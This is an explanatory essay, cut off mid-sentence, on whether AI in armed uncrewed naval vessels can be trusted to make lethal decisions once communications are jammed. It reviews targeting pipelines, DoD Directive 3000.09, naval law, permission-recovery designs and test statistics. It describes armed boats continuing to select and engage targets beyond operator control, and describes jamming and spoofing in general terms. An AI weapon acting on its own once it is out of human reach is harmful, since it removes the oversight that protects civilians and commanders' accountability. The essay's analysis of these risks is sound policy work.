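# Whether AI is reliable enough to make lethal decisions at sea when communications fail

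## How a machine at sea decides, and what it loses when the link fails

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no crew aboard. A person steers it by radio from another ship or from shore, onboard software steers it, or the two share the work. Navies use USVs to patrol, to hunt for mines and submarines and, increasingly, to carry weapons. In October 2026 the acting secretary of the US Navy announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group had deployed with a USV, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* The navy did not identify the vessel or its payload.

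These craft, like the missiles and aerial drones launched from ships, usually depend on radio contact with an operator. Communications are called degraded when that contact becomes slow, intermittent, overloaded or untrustworthy, or is lost entirely. George Galdorisi, a retired US Navy captain who works at a navy research centre, writes in AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* that most of the navy's uncrewed platforms still need a controller the whole time. Operators lose control of those platforms when the link fails. Craft with more capable software can carry on alone, but it is disputed whether that software is reliable enough to choose a target and open fire without human supervision.

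### From a radar echo to a shot

In October 2023 US forces in the Middle East fired small missiles from a T38 Devil Ray, a USV built by MARTAC, and hit a target boat every time. A human operator ashore made the engagement decisions, according to NAVCENT's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea*. A boat like this might be patrolling a busy strait when something new appears on its radar.

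The first step is detection, which establishes only that something is there. Radar software flags echoes that stand out from the background of waves. Camera systems usually use a neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues note in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) that such detectors run in real time but cover a narrow list of categories and fail on scenes unlike their training data. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift, and it matters at nearly every later step.

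The machine next classifies the vessel by type, then identifies which vessel it is and whose. Neural networks do much of the classifying. *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes using machine learning to sort vessels by type so that a USV can obey the international collision regulations, which give different types of vessel different rights of way. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* describes a 2016 demonstration in which boats running software from the same laboratory labelled an unknown vessel harmless or suspicious, then reported to a human supervisor. A "suspicious" label doesn't establish that a vessel is an enemy warship, and a camera that shows a hull and a gun mount can't show who commands the vessel or what they intend.

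Tracking ties successive detections together into one moving object. This is mostly older statistics. A typical filter predicts where the vessel should be, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the filter predicts a range of 1,000 metres, the radar measures 1,040 and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 1,010. When the measurements stop, the filter can keep predicting, but its uncertainty grows with time.

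Then the boat needs a plan for getting closer. Christensen and colleagues describe a common method in which the software simulates a limited set of courses and speeds, scores each for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre, and picks the option with the lowest total. This is optimisation, with the regulations included as hand-written penalties. The calculation is about geometry and has no term for a flag that means divers are in the water.

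Researchers are now trying to fill that kind of gap with language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, plans or commands). Results so far suggest a supporting role. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz and Carlucho, 2026) reports that a language model can turn a mission written in plain English into a sequence of actions, but cannot determine how long a command should run or whether it will make the vehicle drift into an obstacle. Buchholz and Carlucho therefore add an optimiser and a second neural network that predicts the vehicle's motion. Christensen and colleagues use a model that also reads images. It can either stop or choose from a list of short manoeuvres that other software has already checked for open water.

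In the 2023 exercise, a person decided whether to attack. A builder could replace that person with a few lines of hand-written code that fire the weapon if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the target is inside a permitted area and the time is within a permitted period. Such a rule is perfectly predictable, but it inherits any errors made by the detector, the classifier and the position receiver.

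After firing, the boat must use the same cameras and radar to determine whether the target is sinking, burning or untouched, and then decide whether to fire again. This check can detect a miss but not mistaken identity, because the boat would still record a hit if it sank a fishing vessel it had mistaken for a legitimate target.

Much of this chain already runs without a person. Galdorisi describes a 2025 demonstration for the US Joint Staff in which three USVs used cameras, infrared sensors, radar and onboard processing to detect, classify and track simulated threat vessels. The boats shared the contact over a mesh network, in which each can relay messages for the rest, and moved to intercept. The demonstration did not include an attack, and Galdorisi adds that one success is not enough to convince everyone who would have to pay for more.

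### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives the standard definitions, which classify weapons by how their targets are selected. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop.

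A missile that an operator sends against a particular flotilla of enemy vessels is semi-autonomous, even if its own seeker steers the last few miles, because the flotilla counts as a specific group. A type of ship does not, so a missile ordered to "sink any frigate of that class inside this box" is autonomous, though it may use the same hardware as one ordered to "sink that frigate."

A vessel can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. It may steer itself for a week, for example, and still need a person for every shot. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) argued that a mission consists of many activities, each with its own mix of human and machine control, so no single number can describe the whole system's autonomy.

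A broken link also affects the classes differently. A semi-autonomous missile already has its target and can fly on. An operator-supervised weapon loses the supervision that defines its class, and unless it stops firing when contact ends, it becomes an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop.

### Four losses that go by one name

Sailors and engineers use the single phrase "losing comms" for at least four kinds of failure, each of which takes away something different.

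The command link carries orders out and pictures back. An enemy can jam it by blocking the signal with interference, or spoof it by sending a forged order that the receiver accepts as genuine, though good encryption makes spoofing hard. The link can also fail without an enemy. Congestion delays or loses messages when many boats send video over the same limited channel, and whole networks can go down, as the Starlink satellite network did in 2025. Seawater absorbs most radio within a short distance, so submerged craft communicate by sound, which carries little data and travels at roughly 1,500 metres per second. At that speed, a message to a craft 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another ten.

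Satellite positioning uses very weak signals that are separate from the communications link. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so a jammer 20 kilometres from the boat is a thousand times nearer. Since signal strength falls with the square of distance, at equal power the jammer's signal arrives about a million times stronger. Jamming is detectable because the receiver stops producing a position. Spoofing makes the receiver report a wrong position as if it were right, which is serious for an armed boat permitted to fire only inside a certain area, because its software may compute that it is inside when it is miles outside. Submerged craft get no satellite signal. Any craft without a reliable satellite position can estimate where it is by measuring its own motion and adding it up, which works for a while before the estimate drifts.

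The boat's own sensors need no link, and cutting the link does nothing to them. They have their own enemies. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, list rain, snow, haze, darkness and glare for ordinary cameras; hot backgrounds and heavy rain for infrared; wave clutter, rain and interference on the same frequency for radar. They give the standard equation for haze, in which the brightness of each point in the picture is

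g = f·t + A(1 − t)

where f is the brightness in clear air, A is the light that the haze itself scatters, and t is the share of the original light that gets through. For two neighbouring points at the same distance the haze term cancels, and the contrast between them shrinks by the factor t. If a tenth of the light gets through, a grey hull against a grey sea keeps a tenth of its contrast. An enemy can do worse than fog, with decoys that produce a clear image of the wrong thing.

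The fourth loss is data from other vessels. Merchant ships broadcast their name, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and friendly boats pass contacts to one another. Liu and colleagues note that crews can switch AIS off or send false reports, and that its accuracy depends on satellite navigation, so a single GPS jammer can corrupt both a boat's own position and its neighbours' reports. Plans for large fleets depend heavily on this sharing. In Defense News' *Autonomous surface vessels to join Pentagon’s global C2 network* (2025), the head of the boat maker HavocAI describes vessels in constant communication with each other and speaks of sending out thousands. If every boat exchanged data directly with every other, ten boats would need 45 connections and a thousand would need 499,500. Real networks are more efficient, but larger fleets still bring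 congestion, even without jamming.

These losses tend to happen together. An opponent that can jam the command link will probably attack satellite navigation too. In the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, an engineer calls GPS the first link an adversary tries to cut. The software then has to take over when its inputs are least reliable.

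### What the boat does next

Designers settle in advance what a craft does when contact ends. This is its lost-link behaviour, and there are five common choices.

| Behaviour | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Almost nothing | The boat drifts, endangers traffic and is easy to capture |
| Loiter | A position fix or landmark, and fuel | Time, fuel, and a predictable location for an enemy to aim at |
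| Return | A position fix and a clear route | The mission, and perhaps the secrecy of the ship or port it came from |
| Continue the task | Orders that still make sense | Nobody can recall the boat or correct it |
| Attack a target already approved | The ability to find the same target again | The approval may be out of date |

Uncrewed boats can already loiter and return. In 2026 a T38 spent 192 hours at sea off California with no crew or escort, travelled about 400 nautical miles out, held station and came back by itself, according to Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). Doing that while someone is spoofing its position would be harder.

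Christensen and colleagues quote a draft civilian code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, under which an autonomous ship that leaves its designed operating conditions must enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. Their system is meant to keep a boat safe until a person takes over. They cite experiments on inland vessels in which takeover needed more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios, and surveys in which the estimate for merchant ships was minutes. These arrangements assume that a person can take over soon, but if a warship's link is jammed, its operator may be unable to do so for hours.

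A human's approval of a target becomes a weaker safeguard as the delay before the attack grows. Suppose the boat loses sight of an approved vessel that can make 10 metres per second, about 19 knots. After ten minutes, that vessel may be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 113 square kilometres, and in a busy strait other ships will be in the same water. The boat must then identify its target again, and the operator's earlier approval does not make that identification more accurate. The target may also have surrendered in the meantime.

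### The argument from necessity

The argument for letting the machine decide is that a capable enemy will jam communications, and a jammer is a cheap and complete defence against a weapon that cannot fire without a link. Crews and ships that counted on the weapon will suffer. On this argument, a navy that expects to fight under jamming needs weapons that can make lethal decisions on board. Distance strengthens the argument. Shephard quotes the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, contrasting the success of uncrewed systems on land in Ukraine with the problem of crossing 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. Galdorisi goes as far as calling machine-directed action against seaborne threats a strategic imperative.

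The early steps of this argument are strong, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a commander who loses the link has more than two options. The boat can hold fire and keep watching, move until it regains contact, pass a message through another vessel, go home, or attack only targets an operator had already chosen. A navy can also want a machine to operate without the link and still not want it to make lethal decisions. In the Naval Air Warfare Center's demonstration, for example, a drone found its ship by camera and landed on a pitching deck with no GPS and no pilot.

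Defenders of the necessity argument may answer that holding fire can also get people killed, and that an enemy who learns that jammed boats hold fire will jam them more. Both points are true, and they matter most when seconds count, as when missiles are already flying at a ship. They matter least for a boat on a week's patrol that could wait a day to report what it found. The need to fire does not make the classifier more accurate in either case, so even when necessity justifies accepting a risk, someone still has to know how large the risk is.

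### Reliable enough for what

The number of civilian vessels a classifier mislabels as targets depends on how many are in the area. If its false-positive rate (the share of non-targets it wrongly labels as targets) is 1 percent, it will mislabel an average of 0.1 vessels on a nearly empty stretch of ocean with ten civilian vessels. The same software, with the same accuracy, will mislabel an average of ten in a strait with a thousand.

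It depends on the task and the alternative as well. Let B be the gain from hitting a real target, H the harm from hitting the wrong vessel, W the value of the best course that involves no shot, and p the probability that the identification is right. On a crude reckoning, firing beats not firing only when

p > (H + W) / (H + B)

Suppose the harm from a wrong shot is twenty times the gain from a right one. If waiting is worth nothing, p has to exceed about 95 percent. If waiting keeps half the gain, because the boat can follow the vessel until the link returns, the threshold rises to nearly 98 percent. If not firing means that a missile hits a crewed ship, the value of waiting, W, is negative, and at minus five times the gain the threshold falls to about 71 percent. These numbers are invented, and the law sets limits that the calculation leaves out, but the machine does have to be more reliable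 when the alternative to shooting is better.

Analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, reached a similar position from the practical side. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions that a commander or buyer should ask before handing a decision to a machine. One group concerns whether autonomy brings a military advantage in proportion to the risk it adds. Another concerns whether the mission has lasted longer or covered a wider area than the assessment made beforehand allowed for, which is a reasonable concern when a boat is still under way three days after losing contact.

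## What the rules require of a weapon that has lost contact

In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomous weapons. The directive required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. An armed boat that lost contact could finish the attack its operator had ordered but could not search for a new target.

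Testers can check whether a boat follows a rule like that by cutting the link, putting a new target in front of it and seeing whether it fires. The Department of Defense kept the clause when it made administrative changes to the directive in 2017, but left it out of the new version it issued in January 2023.

### What replaced the lost-link clause

The old clause was part of a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary purchasing process. Any weapon outside the list needed approval from three senior officials. The directive therefore did not ban a boat built to choose new targets after losing its link, but it did require those officials to approve it.

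The Department of Defense reached a similar result in 2023 by different means. A semi-autonomous weapon can now skip the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A boat that asks its operator while the link is up, and chooses for itself when the link is down, has such a mode, so it cannot skip the review. But the rules no longer state plainly what designers must prevent the machine from doing. Lost communications still appear in the glossary, in a list of possible causes of failure that also includes jamming, spoofing and decoys.

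| Subject | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not select new targets | No separate rule; a weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless an exemption applies |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| When the weapon cannot keep to the limits | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
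| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed ships and installations | The same, plus uncrewed vessels and networked defence |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the newer text stricter. Under the 2012 wording, someone could argue that a jammed boat had sought input if it sent a request and got no answer. The 2023 wording requires an answer, so a boat with no link has to break off. But this applies only once an attack can't stay within the commander's limits, and those limits can be broad. A commander might allow the boat to attack any frigate of a given class, over three days and a large area of ocean.

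### Who has to approve it, and on what evidence

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

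Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this requirement, as are non-lethal systems that act on equipment, such as jammers. The exemption also covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, a category that fits the automatic guns warships have carried for decades. In 2023 the department added operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, without repeating the condition that the attack be sudden or massed.

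The directive doesn't settle whether that last exemption still covers a USV when its communications are jammed. A strict reader would say the exemption lapses, because it depends on supervision and jamming removes that. But the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one *designed* to let operators step in and stop an engagement, and a jammed boat still has that design, so a more lenient reader would say the exemption still applies.

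The directive sets demanding requirements for the kind of testing a weapon must undergo but does not specify how much. Weapons must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures, which for a naval weapon surely include jamming. Approval does not carry over if the software, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, which is a sensible response to distribution shift. A boat that passed its review for the open Pacific might therefore need another before it patrols a crowded strait.

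The directive sets no maximum false-positive rate and no minimum number of trials. It has the under secretary for research oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and calls for confidence that is "sufficient". The number of trials needed to reach that confidence is a statistical question. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and it expressly rejects the idea that safety means never firing. This definition is reasonable for a weapon, but it makes the standard depend on what someone finds acceptable.

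Before a weapon is fielded, testers must show that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This test is poorly suited to a jammed boat, which can't receive the correction once it has lost its link.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. In 2012 the department barred any waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this ban, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Legislative text in a collection kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons.

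Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. On the lost-link clause, the texts mostly support his account, since a boat that chose its own targets could in principle win approval under either version.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, compared the same two versions. It noticed that the department had removed the word "human" before "operator", but this seems to change little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. More importantly, it observed that the department repeated its long list of ways these weapons can fail, including lost communications and jamming. The department relies on a review to catch these failure modes.

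It is hard for an outsider to judge whether the review catches them. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking how the department carried out the reviews and got little in reply. Horowitz's account of what the directive permits is compatible with critics' view that a confidential approval is weak public evidence of reliability.

### "A human is always in the loop"

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual US forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News saw the manual and reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that it describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

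These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they are a forecast and do not authorise anything. The same manual cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. But if the AI initiates attacks and a person only monitors it, the AI can keep attacking unmonitored after the link is lost.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, so the Pentagon could drop the practice without amending the directive. The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the 2023 text. Its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean judgment that a commander exercises before launch, when choosing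 the area, the hours and the class of target. If a person had to decide on every shot, there would be no autonomous weapons for the senior review to approve.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and orders a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September. No updated version appears to have been made public, so the 2023 text is still the standard for judging a weapon.

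The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. By that definition, a boat beyond radio contact is not controllable until contact returns. An update consistent with the definition would need something like the old lost-link clause.

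NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats fear the administration will use the update to weaken safety protocols and human input. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft with its own rules for autonomous weapons and a thinner House draft that tells the Pentagon to revise the directive, and calls the path to final passage uncertain. Analysts also disagree about how broadly to define an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole software chain that finds, chooses and attacks a target, whereas Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The broader definition would matter for a networked fleet, where one boat may identify the ship that another boat sinks.

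Pressure to field these weapons is growing. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. She writes that creating the command requires a statute, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The Review is probably right, since it cites the provision it relies on.

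In an October letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide what gets scaled up and what gets cut. The letter has no start date for operational testing. Combat is a severe test, but its results come only after the weapon could have hit the wrong ship, and the directive requires realistic testing before fielding, however the weapon is bought. A rival Senate plan would give a similar command its own operational test authority, which risks letting the people who want to field weapons quickly judge whether those weapons are ready.

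### Which ships a navy may attack

Directives and doctrine are American policy, which an administration can rewrite, but the law of war binds every navy and has no exception for weapons that have lost contact. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.

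An enemy warship is a lawful target by its nature, and it is the easiest case for a machine because warships tend to differ from merchant ships in shape, radar emissions and sound. Merchant ships are much harder. A navy may capture an enemy merchant ship, but under the San Remo Manual of 1994, an influential though unofficial restatement of naval law, it may attack one only if the ship does certain things, such as laying mines, carrying troops, sailing under warship escort or resisting a search. Hospital ships and small coastal fishing boats have special protection as long as they keep to their innocent role. A ship can therefore become a lawful target within hours because of something its crew did, and a classifier that has learned only the shapes of hulls cannot detect the change. Nor can it detect when a warship has surrendered and may no longer be attacked, since the ship looks much as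 it did before.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A machine might estimate how many people are aboard a ferry passing its target, but the military advantage depends on events elsewhere in the war. Sinking a tanker on its way to refuel an enemy squadron may bring a large military advantage on Monday but none on Wednesday if someone sinks the squadron on Tuesday. A boat that lost contact on Monday would still be using Monday's estimate of that advantage.

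Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If a boat was jammed, its navy can argue that getting confirmation was not feasible, and a critic can reply that the boat could have waited.

An older rule, the London Protocol of 1936, generally bars a warship from sinking a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. A small USV would have difficulty complying because it has no crew to conduct a search and no room for survivors.

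These duties fall on people, above all on the commander who orders the attack. If the commander expects to lose contact, the legal judgments behind the attack must hold for the whole time the weapon will be alone. Tight limits on time, area and target type therefore serve a legal purpose as well as an engineering one, because they keep those judgments from becoming outdated.

### Mines that break loose

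States faced a simpler version of this problem more than a century ago. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking civilian ships after the fighting ended, and in 1907 governments adopted a convention on naval mines at The Hague. It forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

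In modern terms these are lost-link behaviours, and the required behaviour is to disarm. The drafters assumed that a drifting mine couldn't recognise a passenger ship, so they required a mechanism that would work without that ability.

The comparison has limits. The convention does not name armed USVs, though a boat packed with explosives that has missed its target is very like a torpedo, and Directive 3000.09 excludes mines. A modern boat can also detect far more about its surroundings than a contact mine could. And a navy loses almost nothing when a stray mine disarms itself, but if a patrol boat disarms whenever it loses contact, any enemy with a jammer can disable it. Still, the convention sensibly required navies to design weapons that would be safe once they were beyond recall. A navy could not excuse itself simply by saying it had lost control.

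### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The members left open whether the agreement would be binding. Many states favour banning weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest, with limits on targets, duration and area. Such limits suit a boat whose communications are jammed, because they can be stored on board.

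The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban, and the UN secretary-general has called for a ban. But the treaty's members work by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Even if members agreed to negotiate, new rules would not bind any navy until states had agreed a text and ratified it.

### Permissions that shrink fast and return slowly

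Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, makes the most specific proposal for what a weapon should do as its information gets worse and then better. He calls the set of actions that the software may carry out without fresh human input its permission state. When the link drops, satellite positioning fails or decoys confuse the sensors, a well-designed weapon loses permissions. Oktenli's concern is how it regains them. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

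His answer is an asymmetric rule. Permissions shrink as soon as a mandatory condition fails, but return only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid repeatedly switching the heating on and off around a single temperature.

Some invented numbers show why persistence helps. Suppose a jammed sensor takes ten readings a second and, by chance, one in ten looks clean. If a single clean reading restores permission, the weapon gets it back after about a second on average. If the rule demands n clean readings in a row, and each is clean with probability p, the average wait in readings is

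(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p))

By this formula, getting five clean readings in a row takes about 111,000 readings on average, or roughly three hours. But the formula assumes that each reading is independent of the one before. A spoofer who sends a steady false signal breaks that assumption and can produce five clean readings in half a second. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor, or from a person, is therefore worth more than extra readings from the same sensor.

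In Oktenli's four-part approach, designers first list what must be true before the weapon may navigate, track, nominate a target or attack. They then write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission. Next, they tie any restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission expires if the target track, position fix or software version changes before the shot. Finally, testers try to defeat the recovery rule, for example with pulsed jamming, and record which permissions the weapon holds from moment to moment. Oktenli notes that a Pentagon testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack and in degraded states, but that the permission state is not yet an explicit, standard measure.

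Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy will then jam continuously, and replies that leaving full permission in place doesn't defeat the jamming either, but "simply converts uncertainty into permission." A jammed weapon keeps its options short of firing, and some targets might even stay eligible for attack if several independent onboard sensors agree. He also accepts that a close-in defence against a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a weapon loitering near civilians. Some enemy ships will still escape, but the weapon loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed.

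A navy could use this scheme to bring back the 2012 clause by making a live link one of the conditions for choosing a new target. It could also leave the link off the list, and permission to choose a target would then depend entirely on the sensors. The harder problem is that permissions shrink only when the weapon detects that something is wrong, so a good spoof or decoy would leave its permission to fire unchanged. Oktenli offers a design argument but reports no trials, and experiments are needed to show whether real sensors can detect their own failures.

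## How much proof a claim of reliability needs

Once officials choose an acceptable failure rate and a confidence level, they can use statistics to calculate how many trials would meet Directive 3000.09's standard of "sufficient" confidence. The number is often larger than people expect, and the calculation relies on assumptions that tend not to hold in a war at sea.

### What a clean test record proves

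Suppose a navy wants to show that its boat attacks the wrong vessel in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. (The figure is illustrative, as are the inputs to all the sums that follow.) It runs n trials and sees no wrongful engagement. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The navy can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make its clean record less than 5 percent likely. Solving

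(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives a p of about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has lost nobody in 50 operations can't rule out a death rate of nearly 6 percent.

For a standard of 1 in 1,000, the exact requirement is 2,995 trials with no wrongful engagements. If the boat makes one, the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials. A boat ten times better than the standard, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, still has a 26 percent chance of failing the 2,995-trial test by making at least one wrongful engagement.

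If the navy had to show this separately for five kinds of jamming, three sea states and two levels of light, it would need 89,850 trials without a failure across the 30 combinations. At ten live trials a day, the programme would take more than 24 years.

The navy could avoid most of this work if it knew how often each combination would occur. It could then bound the average failure rate with 2,995 trials drawn at random in those proportions. But an enemy with a jammer can partly choose which combination the boat meets, and the failure rate in that combination could be very high even if the average is low.

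What counts as a trial also matters. Software that classifies ten camera frames a second makes about 2.6 million classifications in a three-day patrol, so even one error per million frames would mean two or three errors per patrol. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a million correctly classified frames of the same trawler are closer to one trial than to a million. A whole encounter is a better unit, if it gives the boat a real chance to attack the wrong target.

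The 3/n bound is deliberately pessimistic, since a perfect boat would also produce a clean record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. This is a good reason not to treat 3/n as a best guess, but an upper bound is the right tool for deciding whether to arm a boat, because that decision requires knowing how unreliable the boat could plausibly be.

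### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 vessel in 100 in the patrol area is hostile, and the boat's classifier flags 95 percent of hostile vessels and 1 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 vessels, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. Only about 49 percent of its alarms would be correct, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate.

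If haze cuts detection to 80 percent and raises the false-positive rate to 5 percent, the software flags 80 hostile vessels and 495 others, and 14 percent of its alarms are correct. In general, if h is the share of vessels that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are correct = d·h / (d·h + f·(1 − h))

Better detection would barely help, because the main problem is the false-positive rate. Even if the classifier in the first example caught every hostile vessel, only about half of its alarms would be correct. In the earlier example, the lowest threshold for firing when waiting does no harm was roughly 95 percent. For 95 percent of alarms to be correct, the navy would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000. Proving that rate would require testing the classifier on about 6,000 civilian vessels without a single false alarm.

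The share of hostile vessels matters just as much, and it doesn't depend on the software. In waters that civilians have mostly left, where half the vessels are hostile, 99 percent of the first classifier's alarms are correct. In a strait where 1 in 1,000 vessels is hostile, 9 percent are. An operator with a working link can check each alarm and reject false ones, such as ferries, but nobody can do this for a boat that has lost its link and has permission to fire on its own alarms.

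### How quickly an approval goes stale

The arithmetic looks better if an operator has already picked out a ship, because the boat only has to find it again. But the search area grows with the square of the time since the boat last detected the ship.

Let ρ be the number of other ships per square mile, q the chance that the boat mistakes any one of them for its target, v the target's speed and t the time. The chance of at least one false match is then

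1 − e^(−ρ·q·π·(vt)²)

For a target moving at 20 knots, with one other ship per 100 square miles and a 1 percent chance of confusing each with the target, the risk grows like this:

| Time since last sighting | Search area (square nautical miles) | Other ships expected in it | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 | 0.35 | 0.35% |
| 30 minutes | 314 | 3.1 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 1,257 | 12.6 | 12% |
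| 2 hours | 5,027 | 50 | 40% |

A commander who would accept a 1 percent chance of a false match should let the approval lapse after about 17 minutes.

A real boat might do better than this. Coastlines and the target's last known course shrink the search area, and a boat that finds the right ship first can stop looking. It might also do worse, because 1 percent is optimistic if the target has sister ships nearby, and a crew that knows it is being hunted will try to hide among other traffic. So the percentages could be far off, but the risk will still grow quickly with time.

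### Why trials aren't independent

These calculations all assume that errors are independent, that every decision has the same chance of error, and that the system will perform on patrol as it did in testing. There are at least four reasons to doubt these assumptions.

The first is distribution shift. Software doesn't have one reliability that it takes everywhere. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability varies with its environment, and that engineers had no way to test it in one environment and calculate how it would do in another. If testers know the failure rate in each kind of scenario and how often each kind occurs, they can work out the total with a formula given by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*,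 a paper about self-driving cars:

overall failure rate = sum of (failure rate in each scenario × how often that scenario occurs)

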